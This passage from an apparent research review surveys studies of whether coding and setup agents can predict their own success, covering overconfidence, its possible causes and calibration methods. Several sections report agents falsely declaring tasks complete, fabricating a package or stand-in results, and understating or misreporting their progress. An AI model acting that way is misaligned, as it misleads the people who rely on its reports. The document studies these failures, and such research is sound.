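*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments with more tasks and more models. The simplest used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families had to estimate their chance of solving each problem, without working through it first. The researchers turned off reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its estimate. The prompt included a warning that an overoptimistic answer could lead to "a very costly mistake".

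Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates to the problems they could solve, with an AUROC clearly above 0.5. This is firmer evidence of discrimination than the SWE-bench Pro results, because 1,140 problems give much narrower intervals than 100. More capable models weren't generally better at forecasting. Only the Claude family improved steadily from weaker to stronger models.

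In another experiment, the models could earn money by accepting contracts to solve BigCodeBench problems. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could still see the results of earlier ones. The researchers repeated this with 512 different sequences. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

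GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate had fallen to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC didn't improve, so it mostly became more cautious about acting on its forecasts. The instructions encouraged this caution by telling the model to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. Even so, every model's mean forecast stayed above 50% throughout.

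The models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were also largely consistent with the probabilities they stated. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold probability that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the money earned so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models lost money mainly because their stated probabilities were too high.

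### An estimate after every tool call

The remaining experiment most closely resembles a coding agent's work. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Each model estimated its own chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution.

Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten were significantly better after submission than after their first tool call at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Models that reasoned at length did no better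 than the others.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell within a run. They quickly became confident on tasks they would eventually solve, which raised AUROC. Their confidence grew more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it kept growing, so in the later steps they were similarly confident on both groups and AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on the submitted solution.

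Claude's confidence therefore rose during the work in this experiment but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The two studies used different Claude models and tasks of different difficulty. In one, the agent judged its own work in progress and could see its earlier estimates, while in the other, a fresh agent read a partial record and looked for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends, so it would be unwise to expect a coding agent's confidence to drift in a particular direction.

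Both studies asked the model for a numerical estimate. Researchers are also training agents to predict their own failures, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), and estimating confidence from a model's internal activity, as in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026).

### Progress reports during the work

Many harnesses collect no probability estimate and rely on the agent to report whether it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested such reports on customer-service tasks, which involve no coding. In one run, a customer's internet connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but declared the task done, and the harness ended the run.

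In the main test, agents handled problems for simulated telephone customers. They had to end each message with a label for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the simulated system's state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time while the task was partly done.

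Most of these mistakes understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and the other 10% to 18% claimed completion. The newest models tended instead to understate progress on completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra labelled every partly done task correctly, not counting a formatting error that made its labels unreadable to the harness. But it labelled only 48% of completed tasks as completed, and its wrong labels all named an earlier stage. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved.

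Agents may be especially likely to call a setup finished when they can treat the missing part as another system's job. In scripted tasks about scheduling and customer support, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false completion reports rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, although the step was unfinished in both cases. The experiment made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The agent that fabricated a package for `feedpin` had reasoned similarly, noting that a build job normally installs the package.

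### Newer models

The models in the two main coding studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much more capable. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It covers terminal tasks such as configuring systems, repairing repositories and managing services, which are closer to setup work than SWE-bench tasks are. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 and two small 9-billion-parameter models each estimated their chance of success from the task description alone. The researchers then ran each model on each task up to 32 times to compare its forecast with a success rate instead of a single outcome.

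| Model | Easier benchmark, success rate | Overconfidence | Harder benchmark, success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | +13 points | 62% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | +22 points | 32% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | +38 points | 22% | +41 points |

GLM-5.2 was far less overconfident than the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but it also had easier tasks. Its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, no better than the score of about 0.20 it would have received by always forecasting its success rate. The small models' forecasts were considerably worse than constant forecasts of their own success rates.

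A model's high estimate of its own success can be uninformative. On a task to build a web service that authenticates users with tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its estimate, while Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked coding agents to predict their scores rather than their chance of success. The agents had to find and run specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They overestimated their scores on average, and the smallest of three Qwen models overestimated most. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model. Giving agents more information about the task reduced the error, especially when it included a full recipe. Telling them to verify their answers had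 little effect, but a tool that scored their work against the reference solution cut the error sharply. Most real setups have no reference solution, although checking whether a program runs can serve a similar purpose.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested research judgement in October 2026 and covers the newest models with published forecasts. Six models each proposed small machine-learning experiments and estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold the model had set. Other agents then ran the experiments. Muse Spark 1.3 and the three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave probabilities that were too high on average, while the two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, gave probabilities that were too low.

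These forecasts were also more informative, with an overall Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.24 for forecasts that used the pass rate on the other research papers in the study. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were too high on average but still scored 0.12. Only 20% of its experiments passed, so forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.16.

Kanke asked about the result of an experiment that another agent would run, so a low estimate could reflect doubt about the hypothesis rather than about the ability to test it. These estimates therefore don't show that current Claude models underestimate their chances on coding tasks, but they are evidence against the idea that every language model gives inflated probabilities whatever the question.

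### What carries over to installs

The coding benchmarks mostly supply a working environment. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, the repository was already on the machine, and Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents ready-made environments with the required libraries. An agent that estimates a 70% chance of success on these benchmarks is judging whether it can write the right code, and has little reason to consider a missing driver or a package on a private server.

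The size of the overconfidence can't be assumed to carry over to setup tasks, because success rates on setup benchmarks vary so widely. Forecasts adjust to difficulty to some extent. Between Suvarna and colleagues' easier and harder benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points and its mean forecast by about 17. But those models could tell from the task description that the work was harder, while a description of an install rarely mentions problems such as the machine having the wrong compiler.

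The repository holds most of what an agent needs to judge a bug fix, but whether an install will work also depends on the machine, remote servers and whatever versions are current that day. This is the best reason to expect worse forecasts for installs, at least before the work starts. *EnvSimBench* is consistent with this, since the models it tested foresaw most failures when they had both the source code and the stored data.

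Forecasts made after the work could be better for installs than for code changes. A bug fix can be wrong without producing any error, but a broken install often prints one, and the agent can run the program to check it. On *DeployBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decisions to end a run separated good setups from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with at most 0.64 for Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. The comparison is loose because the *DeployBench* figure partly reflects runs that hit a time limit, which are easy to recognise as likely failures.

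Agents can also be good at recognising that a task is impossible. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made blocked versions of ordinary terminal tasks, for example by removing something the task needed. One blocked task was to recover eleven lost records when only five had ever existed. When asked how likely each task was to be feasible, GPT-5.5 separated feasible from blocked tasks with an AUROC of 0.89.

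In a separate test on 64 blocked tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84%). But it responded fully correctly in only 26 (41%), meaning that it stopped and gave the right reason without making up a result. The agents that quoted the rule against stand-ins and then broke it also failed to act on what they knew. Feasibility also differs from the agent's own chance of success, since an agent can correctly judge that an install is possible and still fail to complete it.

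### A matching study of setups

The most informative experiment would give agents the same projects both with a working environment and on a bare machine, and ask them to forecast their chance of completing the task in each case. If the success rate fell from 60% with a working environment to 30% on a bare machine, but the mean forecast fell only from 75% to 70%, overconfidence would grow from 15 points to 40. The extra 25 points would come from underestimating environment trouble. Comparing separate benchmarks can't isolate this effect, because their projects also differ.

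Each forecast would need a precise target, such as "`run_glue.py` will start and write its results file". Otherwise an agent might take success to mean only that the packages installed. The agent should estimate the setup and the later coding work separately, since a single number could hide doubts about either. It would be useful to ask for estimates before the agent sees the machine, after it inspects it, after each failed command and after its last check. A fresh copy of the model should also estimate from the same record, to show whether the working agent knows more or is just biased toward its own work.

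Some of the projects should be impossible to set up, as in Chen and colleagues' blocked tasks. A few obstacles should appear only during the work, since those were the hardest for their agents. Even with a harness tuned on the same tasks, the agent stopped properly in 44% of the cases where the obstacle appeared during the work (only nine tasks), compared with 65% to 97% when it was visible from the start.

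The study would need repeated runs, because a single run is partly luck. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, 42% of configurations finished in some of their five runs but not others. A 50% forecast is correct for a setup that works half the time, but it will look wrong after any single run.

Such a study would also need many projects. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' interval for the AUROC of GPT's forecasts before starting work extended about 0.125 on each side. Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a margin of 0.05 would take about 625 projects. DeployBench has 51 tasks, which would give a margin of about 0.18, usually too wide to distinguish useful forecasts from guesses. EnvBench has 994 projects, but its static check for Python rejects some working setups, so the researchers would have to write better verifiers for several hundred projects.

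## Why models may expect success

Software manuals and tutorials mostly show commands that work. A typical guide prints an install command and goes straight on to the next step, as if nothing could go wrong. Language models learn from a great deal of this text, so one conjecture about overconfident coding agents is that they expect commands to succeed because the commands in their training text usually did. For this to be the explanation, four things have to be true:

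- Manuals and tutorials mostly show commands working.
- Models pick up from text how often commands work.
- This expectation survives the training that comes afterwards.
- It governs what a model predicts for a particular machine.

No published experiment appears to have tested the conjecture directly, by varying the share of documentation in a model's training data and measuring how often the model then expects success. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) comes close. It removed comments, changelogs and licence notices from Bash scripts and trained a model on the bare commands, but its aim was to produce better scripts rather than better predictions.

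### What manuals show and what machines do

The first premise is plausible for manuals. The tldr project is a collection of short, volunteer-written pages with example commands. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) built a test of 9,930 shell commands, taking all 1,986 valid ones from tldr. The researchers made the 7,944 invalid ones, for example by adding an option the program doesn't have.

A command from a correct page can still fail on a particular machine. The test machine had only 546 of the 6,474 tools with a tldr page. A command copied from the page for any other tool would normally have failed because the program was missing.

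Several studies suggest that installation instructions are often inadequate. Eliseeva and colleagues cite the survey mentioned in the first section, in which 68% of developers considered incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue. They also cite a study in which people found setting up the repository the hardest part of reproducing language-processing research. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites two studies of published research code. In one, only 25% of R files ran successfully the first time. In the other, over 90% of Jupyter notebooks did not document their external dependencies.

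The survey counts developers who complain, and an R file can crash for reasons unrelated to its environment, so these figures don't measure how often installation instructions fail. Eliseeva and colleagues' screening of projects for EnvBench gives more direct evidence. Their fixed script read each project's configuration files and installed what they listed. It set up 62 of 391 Python projects (15.9%) and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects (31.6%). The true success rates for ordinary projects may be higher, because the Python check rejects some working setups and the sample left out projects that come with a ready-made Docker configuration. Still, a model that trusted a project's stated requirements would expect success far too often.

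But models are also trained on issue trackers and question sites, which are full of errors because people post there when something breaks and rarely when an install works. For some packages, the training text may well show failures more often than users encounter them. Nobody seems to have counted how often commands succeed across web text as a whole, so the claim that training text mostly shows success is much less certain for all of a model's training text than for manuals alone.

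### How text could teach a success rate

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. It learns separate frequencies for different contexts. If the training text describes a million installs in tutorials, of which 98% work, and 100,000 in issue reports, of which 5% work, then about 90% of all the installs work. But a well-trained model would rarely give an install a 90% chance of working. It would give it a 98% chance in a tutorial and a 5% chance in an issue report.

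This is a problem for the simplest form of the conjecture, because doubling the number of tutorials would raise the overall success rate without changing either rate the model uses. The conjecture also depends on an agent's terminal looking more like a tutorial than a bug report, at least until the first error appears.

Training text can change what a model expects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training produced an increase of 8 to 15 points in a measure of how strongly models expected negative treatment, in all three of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Expectations about treatment are very different from expectations about whether software will install.

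The probability a model states may come from a different source than its expectation. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), Xia, Schoenegger and Roth studied open models whose training data is public. Each model answered a factual question and then gave the probability that its answer was right. The researchers retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated which examples influenced the stated probability more by comparing the directions in which each example would push the model's parameters.

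Training examples about the subject had more influence than general talk about confidence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, and in about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. The larger model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on the general talk than on what it had read about the subject. These figures rest on estimates of influence, which weren't checked by retraining the models without the examples. If coding agents behave similarly, an answer of "80%" may have little to do with any success rate they learned from manuals.

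### Libraries that agents take for granted

The best evidence about environments comes from *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026), which attributes agents' mistakes about dependencies to expectations learned in training. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks in each of four languages. They asked for a complete project for a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language's own tools installed. They then ran each project in a fresh container and sent any error back to the agent, up to ten times.

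| Agent | C++ projects that failed at first | Failures from a missing system library | Of these, repaired after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 of 50 | 28 | 28 |
| Codex | 28 of 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 10 of 50 | 0 | – |

The missing libraries were common ones such as OpenSSL and SQLite. Vangala and Malik argue that the agents learned from code written on developers' well-equipped machines and therefore assume that such libraries are present. The quick repairs fit this account, since the agents could fix the problem once an error message showed what was missing.

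However, the study did not vary the agents' training or ask them for forecasts. Documentation also doesn't easily explain the differences between agents, because all three companies presumably train on much the same public manuals. Gemini's first attempts worked in 80% of the C++ tasks and 32% of the Python tasks, while Claude's worked in 36% and 86%. A shared expectation that commands succeed would not produce these opposite patterns. A C++ project can either download a library during the build or look for a copy on the machine, and the agents may differ in which they usually choose.

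The test may also have been too strict with some of the C++ projects. C++ has no standard package manager, so developers often tell users in the README to install a system library first. Vangala and Malik define a run as using the code and the dependency file but not the README, so these instructions may not have counted.

Vangala and Malik also had Claude attempt every task three times, and it never declared the same dependencies in all three attempts. On tasks that needed only the language's standard library, it still added outside packages about 92% of the time. Both results suggest that the agent relies on what projects usually contain rather than on a firm belief about the project at hand. Adding packages this way makes a failed install more likely, because each one can fail, but it isn't the same as expecting the install to succeed.

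### A typical machine in place of the real one

An agent can also be overconfident without any general expectation of success, if it assumes that whatever it can't see is normal. A careful forecast averages over the possible states $s$ of the machine:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{what the agent has seen})\; P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the relevant part of the machine is typical. A command works 98% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. The correct forecast is about 90%, but a model that assumes a typical machine gives 98%. This error compounds over a setup. If ten commands each depend on a different, independent fact about the machine, the chance that all ten work is about 36%, while the model's forecasts imply 82%.

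This would explain the earlier contrast between the `eth0` script that Imgrund and colleagues used and the tool calls in *EnvSimBench*. The general-purpose models that Ko and colleagues tested had a list of installed packages, and their tendency to predict failure also fits this explanation.

Experience on the machine may not correct the assumption quickly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) gives the probability that a rule which matters in a share $r$ of cases never shows up in $N$ random observations:

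$$(1-r)^N$$

If a rule matters in 1% of cases, there is still a 37% chance that it matters in none of 100 observations. A learner then can't recover the rule from those observations and needs prior knowledge or a description of it. Similarly, an agent can run a hundred successful commands without using the one library its user needs. In the study's experiments, language models wrote simulators from a set of rules and failed to infer a missing rule even when examples demonstrated it.

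This explanation overlaps with the documentation conjecture, because a model has to learn what is typical from some text, and manuals are an obvious source. But when a command fails on most machines, a model that assumes a typical machine should predict failure, while one that has learned that documented commands work should predict success. The flag in the `du -Ah` script was so new that most machines would have rejected it, yet both world models predicted success. This favours the documentation conjecture, but it is only one script.

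Missing information about the machine can't fully explain why models expect success, because describing the machine doesn't always help. Vangala and Malik's prompt told Claude that the machine had only the language's tools, but Claude's C++ projects still relied on OpenSSL. Similarly, in the PrEx test, models given new rules for a programming language often went back to the familiar ones.

### Training on runs that worked

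Developers often train agents only on records of successful runs. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that teaches a coding agent to write a forecast before each action. The method's first stage used only successful runs, 12,500 on code repositories and 30,161 on terminal tasks.

A model trained only on successful runs still sees errors, because those runs usually contain failed commands, but every error it sees is eventually followed by a working result. If this biases the model, it should make the model expect problems to get solved, which would inflate its forecasts for whole tasks more than for single commands.

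Other training data hides environment problems more directly. CWM learned from agents that worked in ready-made containers. The setup scripts from Eliseeva and colleagues' Bash agent leave out every failed command, so a model trained only on scripts like these would have no examples of a setup command failing.

Ge and colleagues then trained the agent's forecasts against the real results of its own actions, and the largest model's share of correct predictions about tests rose from 44% to 69%. Its forecasts had been poor after the first stage, but they weren't necessarily too optimistic, because the figure doesn't separate overly optimistic predictions from overly pessimistic ones. Another weakness of the first stage was that the model practised on forecasts written with hindsight, which the researchers had filled in from the recorded results.

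The most direct evidence that successful examples bias predictions comes from robotics. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate a video of what a robot will do, given a starting image and an action. The researchers changed successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. Many models still generated a video of the robot completing the task.

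One of these models, DreamDojo, came in versions with and without extra training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of which showed successful attempts. In the small model, this training raised the share of normal tasks completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered the score for showing failures correctly from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. In the large model, that score was 12.8 both with and without the training.

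The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of successful examples, because the extra training also taught the model about a particular robot. A model that completes only 14% of normal tasks may also score higher on showing failures just because it rarely shows success. A cleaner test would train two copies of the model on the same number of recordings, with failures included for only one of them.

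### Post-training and the wording of the question

After pre-training, developers turn a model into an assistant with further training on instructions, example answers and people's preferences. This post-training could create an optimistic habit or remove one. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied its effect with 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether somebody will pass an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success, $s^{+}$, and separately for the probability of failure, $s^{-}$, both in per cent. From these they calculated a score:

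$$\text{skew} = s^{+} - (100 - s^{-})$$

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative scores.

These labels are misleading because the formula equals $s^{+} + s^{-} - 100$, so overstating the chance of failure raises the score as much as overstating the chance of success. A model that gave a fair coin toss a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, although it would be very optimistic. The score measures whether a model overstates the chance of whichever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave averages above 50% for both success and failure.

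OptimismBench is therefore better evidence that wording affects estimates than that models are optimistic. Asking "how likely is this to succeed?" seems to raise most models' estimates, and researchers usually ask coding agents this way. When a scenario stated the success rate, the models repeated it and the effect disappeared. Replacing one sentence of bad news in the background information with one of good news raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 21 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. A README that calls installation easy might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested that.

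The wording of a question also changes models' forecasts about code. When Kaddour and colleagues prompted three models to look for bugs, their forecasts of success fell, but all three remained overconfident, so the wording of the ordinary question can't have caused all of the overconfidence.

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training. The skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models, but rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and by 54 points in a small Gemma model. Before post-training, six of the 11 models had positive scores and five had negative scores, so pre-training had not skewed them all in the same direction. The evidence is limited because some models often failed to answer in the required format before post-training, and none of the scenarios involved code. But if post-training can change answers to probability questions this much, it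 may also remove an expectation learned from manuals.

In tests on real coding problems by Barkan and colleagues, only the Claude family showed a trend towards less overconfidence. This again suggests that the cause is something companies do differently, rather than the public text they all train on. Better coding ability may also have contributed, because a model that solves more problems has less room to overestimate itself.

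### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers would have to vary the training text, the post-training and the information about the machine separately to find out which of these explanations is right. To vary the training text, they could further train one copy of a small open model on accounts of installs that nearly always work, a second on accounts in which half the installs fail, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. The two sets of accounts should cover the same packages, commands and error messages in the same style, so that they differ only in success rate.

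Each copy would then have four versions, making 12 models in total. One version would get no post-training, one would be trained only on successful agent runs, one would be trained on a mixture of successful and failed runs, and one would get ordinary assistant training. Training each model three times with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

For the test, the researchers would run real install commands in containers and change the machine instead of the command. For example, they could remove a header file, install an older version of Python or block a server. The invalid commands in *Look Before You Leap* would be less suitable, because a model can often recognise a malformed command without knowing anything about the machine. The test should also include some commands that fail on most machines but work on the test machine.

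Every model would receive each command both with and without a description of the machine. The description could combine the container snapshot from the *Qwen-AgentWorld* prompt with the package list and time limit from Ko and colleagues' prompt.

The researchers should ask for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate conversations. The average of the two implied forecasts removes much of the effect of wording:

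$$\text{balanced forecast} = \frac{s^{+} + (100 - s^{-})}{2}$$

If a model, asked separately, gives a command a 90% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure, its balanced forecast is 80%, the average of 90% and 70%. If 60% of such commands work, the model looks overconfident by 30 points when asked only about success, and 10 of those points come from the wording. Models without post-training often can't answer such questions properly, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to the success message and the error message.

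| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Success rates learned from documentation | The copy that read about working installs gives higher forecasts, even with the machine described and after every kind of post-training |
| A typical machine assumed | Describing the machine removes most of the overconfidence; without a description, forecasts are too low for commands that usually fail but work here |
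| Training on successful runs | Models trained only on successful runs give higher forecasts than those trained on mixed runs, especially for whole setups |
| Assistant training | Forecasts shift by a similar amount in all three copies |
| Wording | The two stated probabilities add up to more than 100%, and the balanced forecast is close to the real success rate |

More than one explanation could be right, and they could interact. For instance, if the training text changed the forecasts only when the machine was hidden from the model, that would suggest that models learn from documentation what a typical machine looks like, rather than that commands generally succeed.

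The result might not carry over to the largest models, which are trained on far more text and get far more post-training. Adding text at the end of training may also have a different effect from mixing in the same text from the start. But anyone with access to current models could run part of the experiment without training, by varying the description of the machine and the wording of the question to see how much of the overconfidence is left for training to explain.

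## Methods for improving an agent's estimates

Developers can correct an agent's estimates without knowing why they are too high. If the estimates are simply inflated, Platt scaling can lower them. But it can't show which setups are broken, and the bug-finding prompts that Kaddour and colleagues tried didn't clearly help with that either. Researchers have therefore looked for better evidence in the model's internal activations, the record of the run and uncertainty about individual steps. They have also trained agents to state their confidence more accurately.

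### Reading confidence from internal activations

While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it derives each next word. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, from September 2026, estimates an agent's chance of success from these numbers. Its best estimator on most tasks, the Action Representation Probe, takes the activations of the model's last layer at the end of each command. It leaves out the final "submit" command, averages the rest over the run and compresses the average into 64 numbers, $u$. The estimate is then

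$$\hat{c} = g\bigl(\sigma(w^\top u + b)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g$ is Platt scaling. The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on runs whose outcomes they know. A second estimator, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, uses 28 measures of how the activations change from one step to the next.

The most relevant test has 200 Bash tasks, such as handling files and administering a system, with up to ten commands each. The agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, succeeded on 33.5% of them. The researchers compared their estimators with two that use only token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. The simpler one averages them. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, summarises them in 48 features (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026, *Agentic Confidence Calibration*).

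| Estimator | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, calibrated | 0.627 | 0.218 | 0.112 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.743 | 0.196 | 0.095 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.814 | 0.162 | 0.070 |

Always forecasting 33.5% would have scored a Brier of 0.223. The average token probability was barely better, and the probe was 27% better. With only 67 successes, the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC is about 0.75 to 0.88 by a standard approximation, so its lead over the next two estimators is uncertain. The lead also depends on the model. On the same tasks with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, behind Latent Trajectory Dynamics (0.727) and Holistic Trajectory Calibration (0.698).

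A larger doubt is that the probe may only recognise hard tasks. Such a probe would also have scored well, because each agent attempted each task once. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two issues from the web framework Django. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A forecaster that knows only these rates gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either issue it gets 0.50, because it gives every attempt the same forecast.

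To separate the two abilities, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs in which two models attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times. The runs came from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which found that simple probes could predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead. The new probes' average AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations.

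These probes used activations from the tenth turn or earlier, whereas the Bash probe used the whole run. Later activations may well contain more information about how a particular attempt is going. But the Bash probe's score of 0.814 measures how well it judges finished runs, and doesn't show that it could stop a bad command in time, as its designers hope.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, instead trains the agent to state better numbers. After each action the agent writes down its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the attempt ends, each of its steps earns a reward:

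$$r = w_1\bigl[1-(c-Y)^2\bigr] + w_2\,4c(1-c) + 0.2\,e$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $e$ is 1 if the agent wrote its confidence in the required format. The first term is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, and an agent gets the highest average value from it by stating the confidence it actually holds. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% gives 0.79 on average and stating 90% gives 0.43.

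The second term keeps the agent from always answering 0% or 100%, but it also pulls answers towards 50%. In one version ($w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.1$), an agent whose true chance is $p$ gets the highest expected reward by stating $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so it would state about 18% when the true chance is 5.7%. Two other versions replaced this term with one that rewards confidence that differs from the task average. Their calibration error was about half as large (0.05 against 0.11), which is consistent with the original term pulling answers towards 50%.

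The main test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each of 120 rounds, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters made six attempts at each of four tasks, and the outcomes served as training labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Much of that improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant estimate of 5.7% would have scored 0.054. The agent also got better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. Over the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

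The better ranking came from recognising tasks the agent would fail. AUROC measured before the game replied to the agent's first action rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 with training. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement in any version. This is partly because, when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers confidence at every step and gives the agent nothing to distinguish one attempt from another.

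The finding may not hold everywhere. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones early on, but the gain disappeared when the researchers counted all steps.

For installs, the method would depend heavily on how success is judged. If passing tests counted as success, an agent that fabricated a dependency would be rewarded for being confident that the setup worked. Ge and colleagues' training scores forecasts about single commands against their real results, and it would have a similar weakness if it relied on exit codes.

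### Predicting failure from the record of a run

A separate program can also predict whether a run will fail by reading the agent's commands and their output, without access to the agent's model. But a run can fail because the issue is hard, because the model is weak, or because this attempt went wrong and another might succeed. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (November 2026), Shi and Assunção tried to separate these causes in 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, 994 of which failed.

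The researchers trained their predictors on the text of a run's first 10, 20 or 40 steps, without the issue description or the model's name. They compared these predictors with two scores that use nothing from the run itself. One is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and the other is the overall failure rate of the model that made the run. The table gives AUROC for the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps.

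| Score | All pairs of runs | Pairs on the same issue | Same issue, weaker model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of other models on the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Predictor reading the full record so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

More than 99% of the pairs used to calculate an ordinary AUROC compare runs on different issues, so a score that only reflects how hard each issue is does very well. Comparing only runs on the same issue removes that advantage, and the predictor's AUROC is then 0.61. But it ranked most pairs wrongly when the weaker model had solved an issue that the stronger one failed, apparently because it had learned to recognise weaker models by their style of work.

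Shi and Assunção also held difficulty fixed with a conditional logit. Suppose the log-odds that run $i$ fails are $\alpha + x_i$, where $\alpha$ is the difficulty of the issue and $x_i$ combines the model's failure rate with the predictor's score. If exactly one of two runs on the issue failed, the probability that it was run $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ failed}) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_i}+e^{x_j}}$$

The difficulty $\alpha$ cancels, so it can't help the predictor. In this test, none of the 18 predictors did better than knowing which model had made each run. Adding their scores to issue difficulty and model identity also barely changed the ordinary AUROC.

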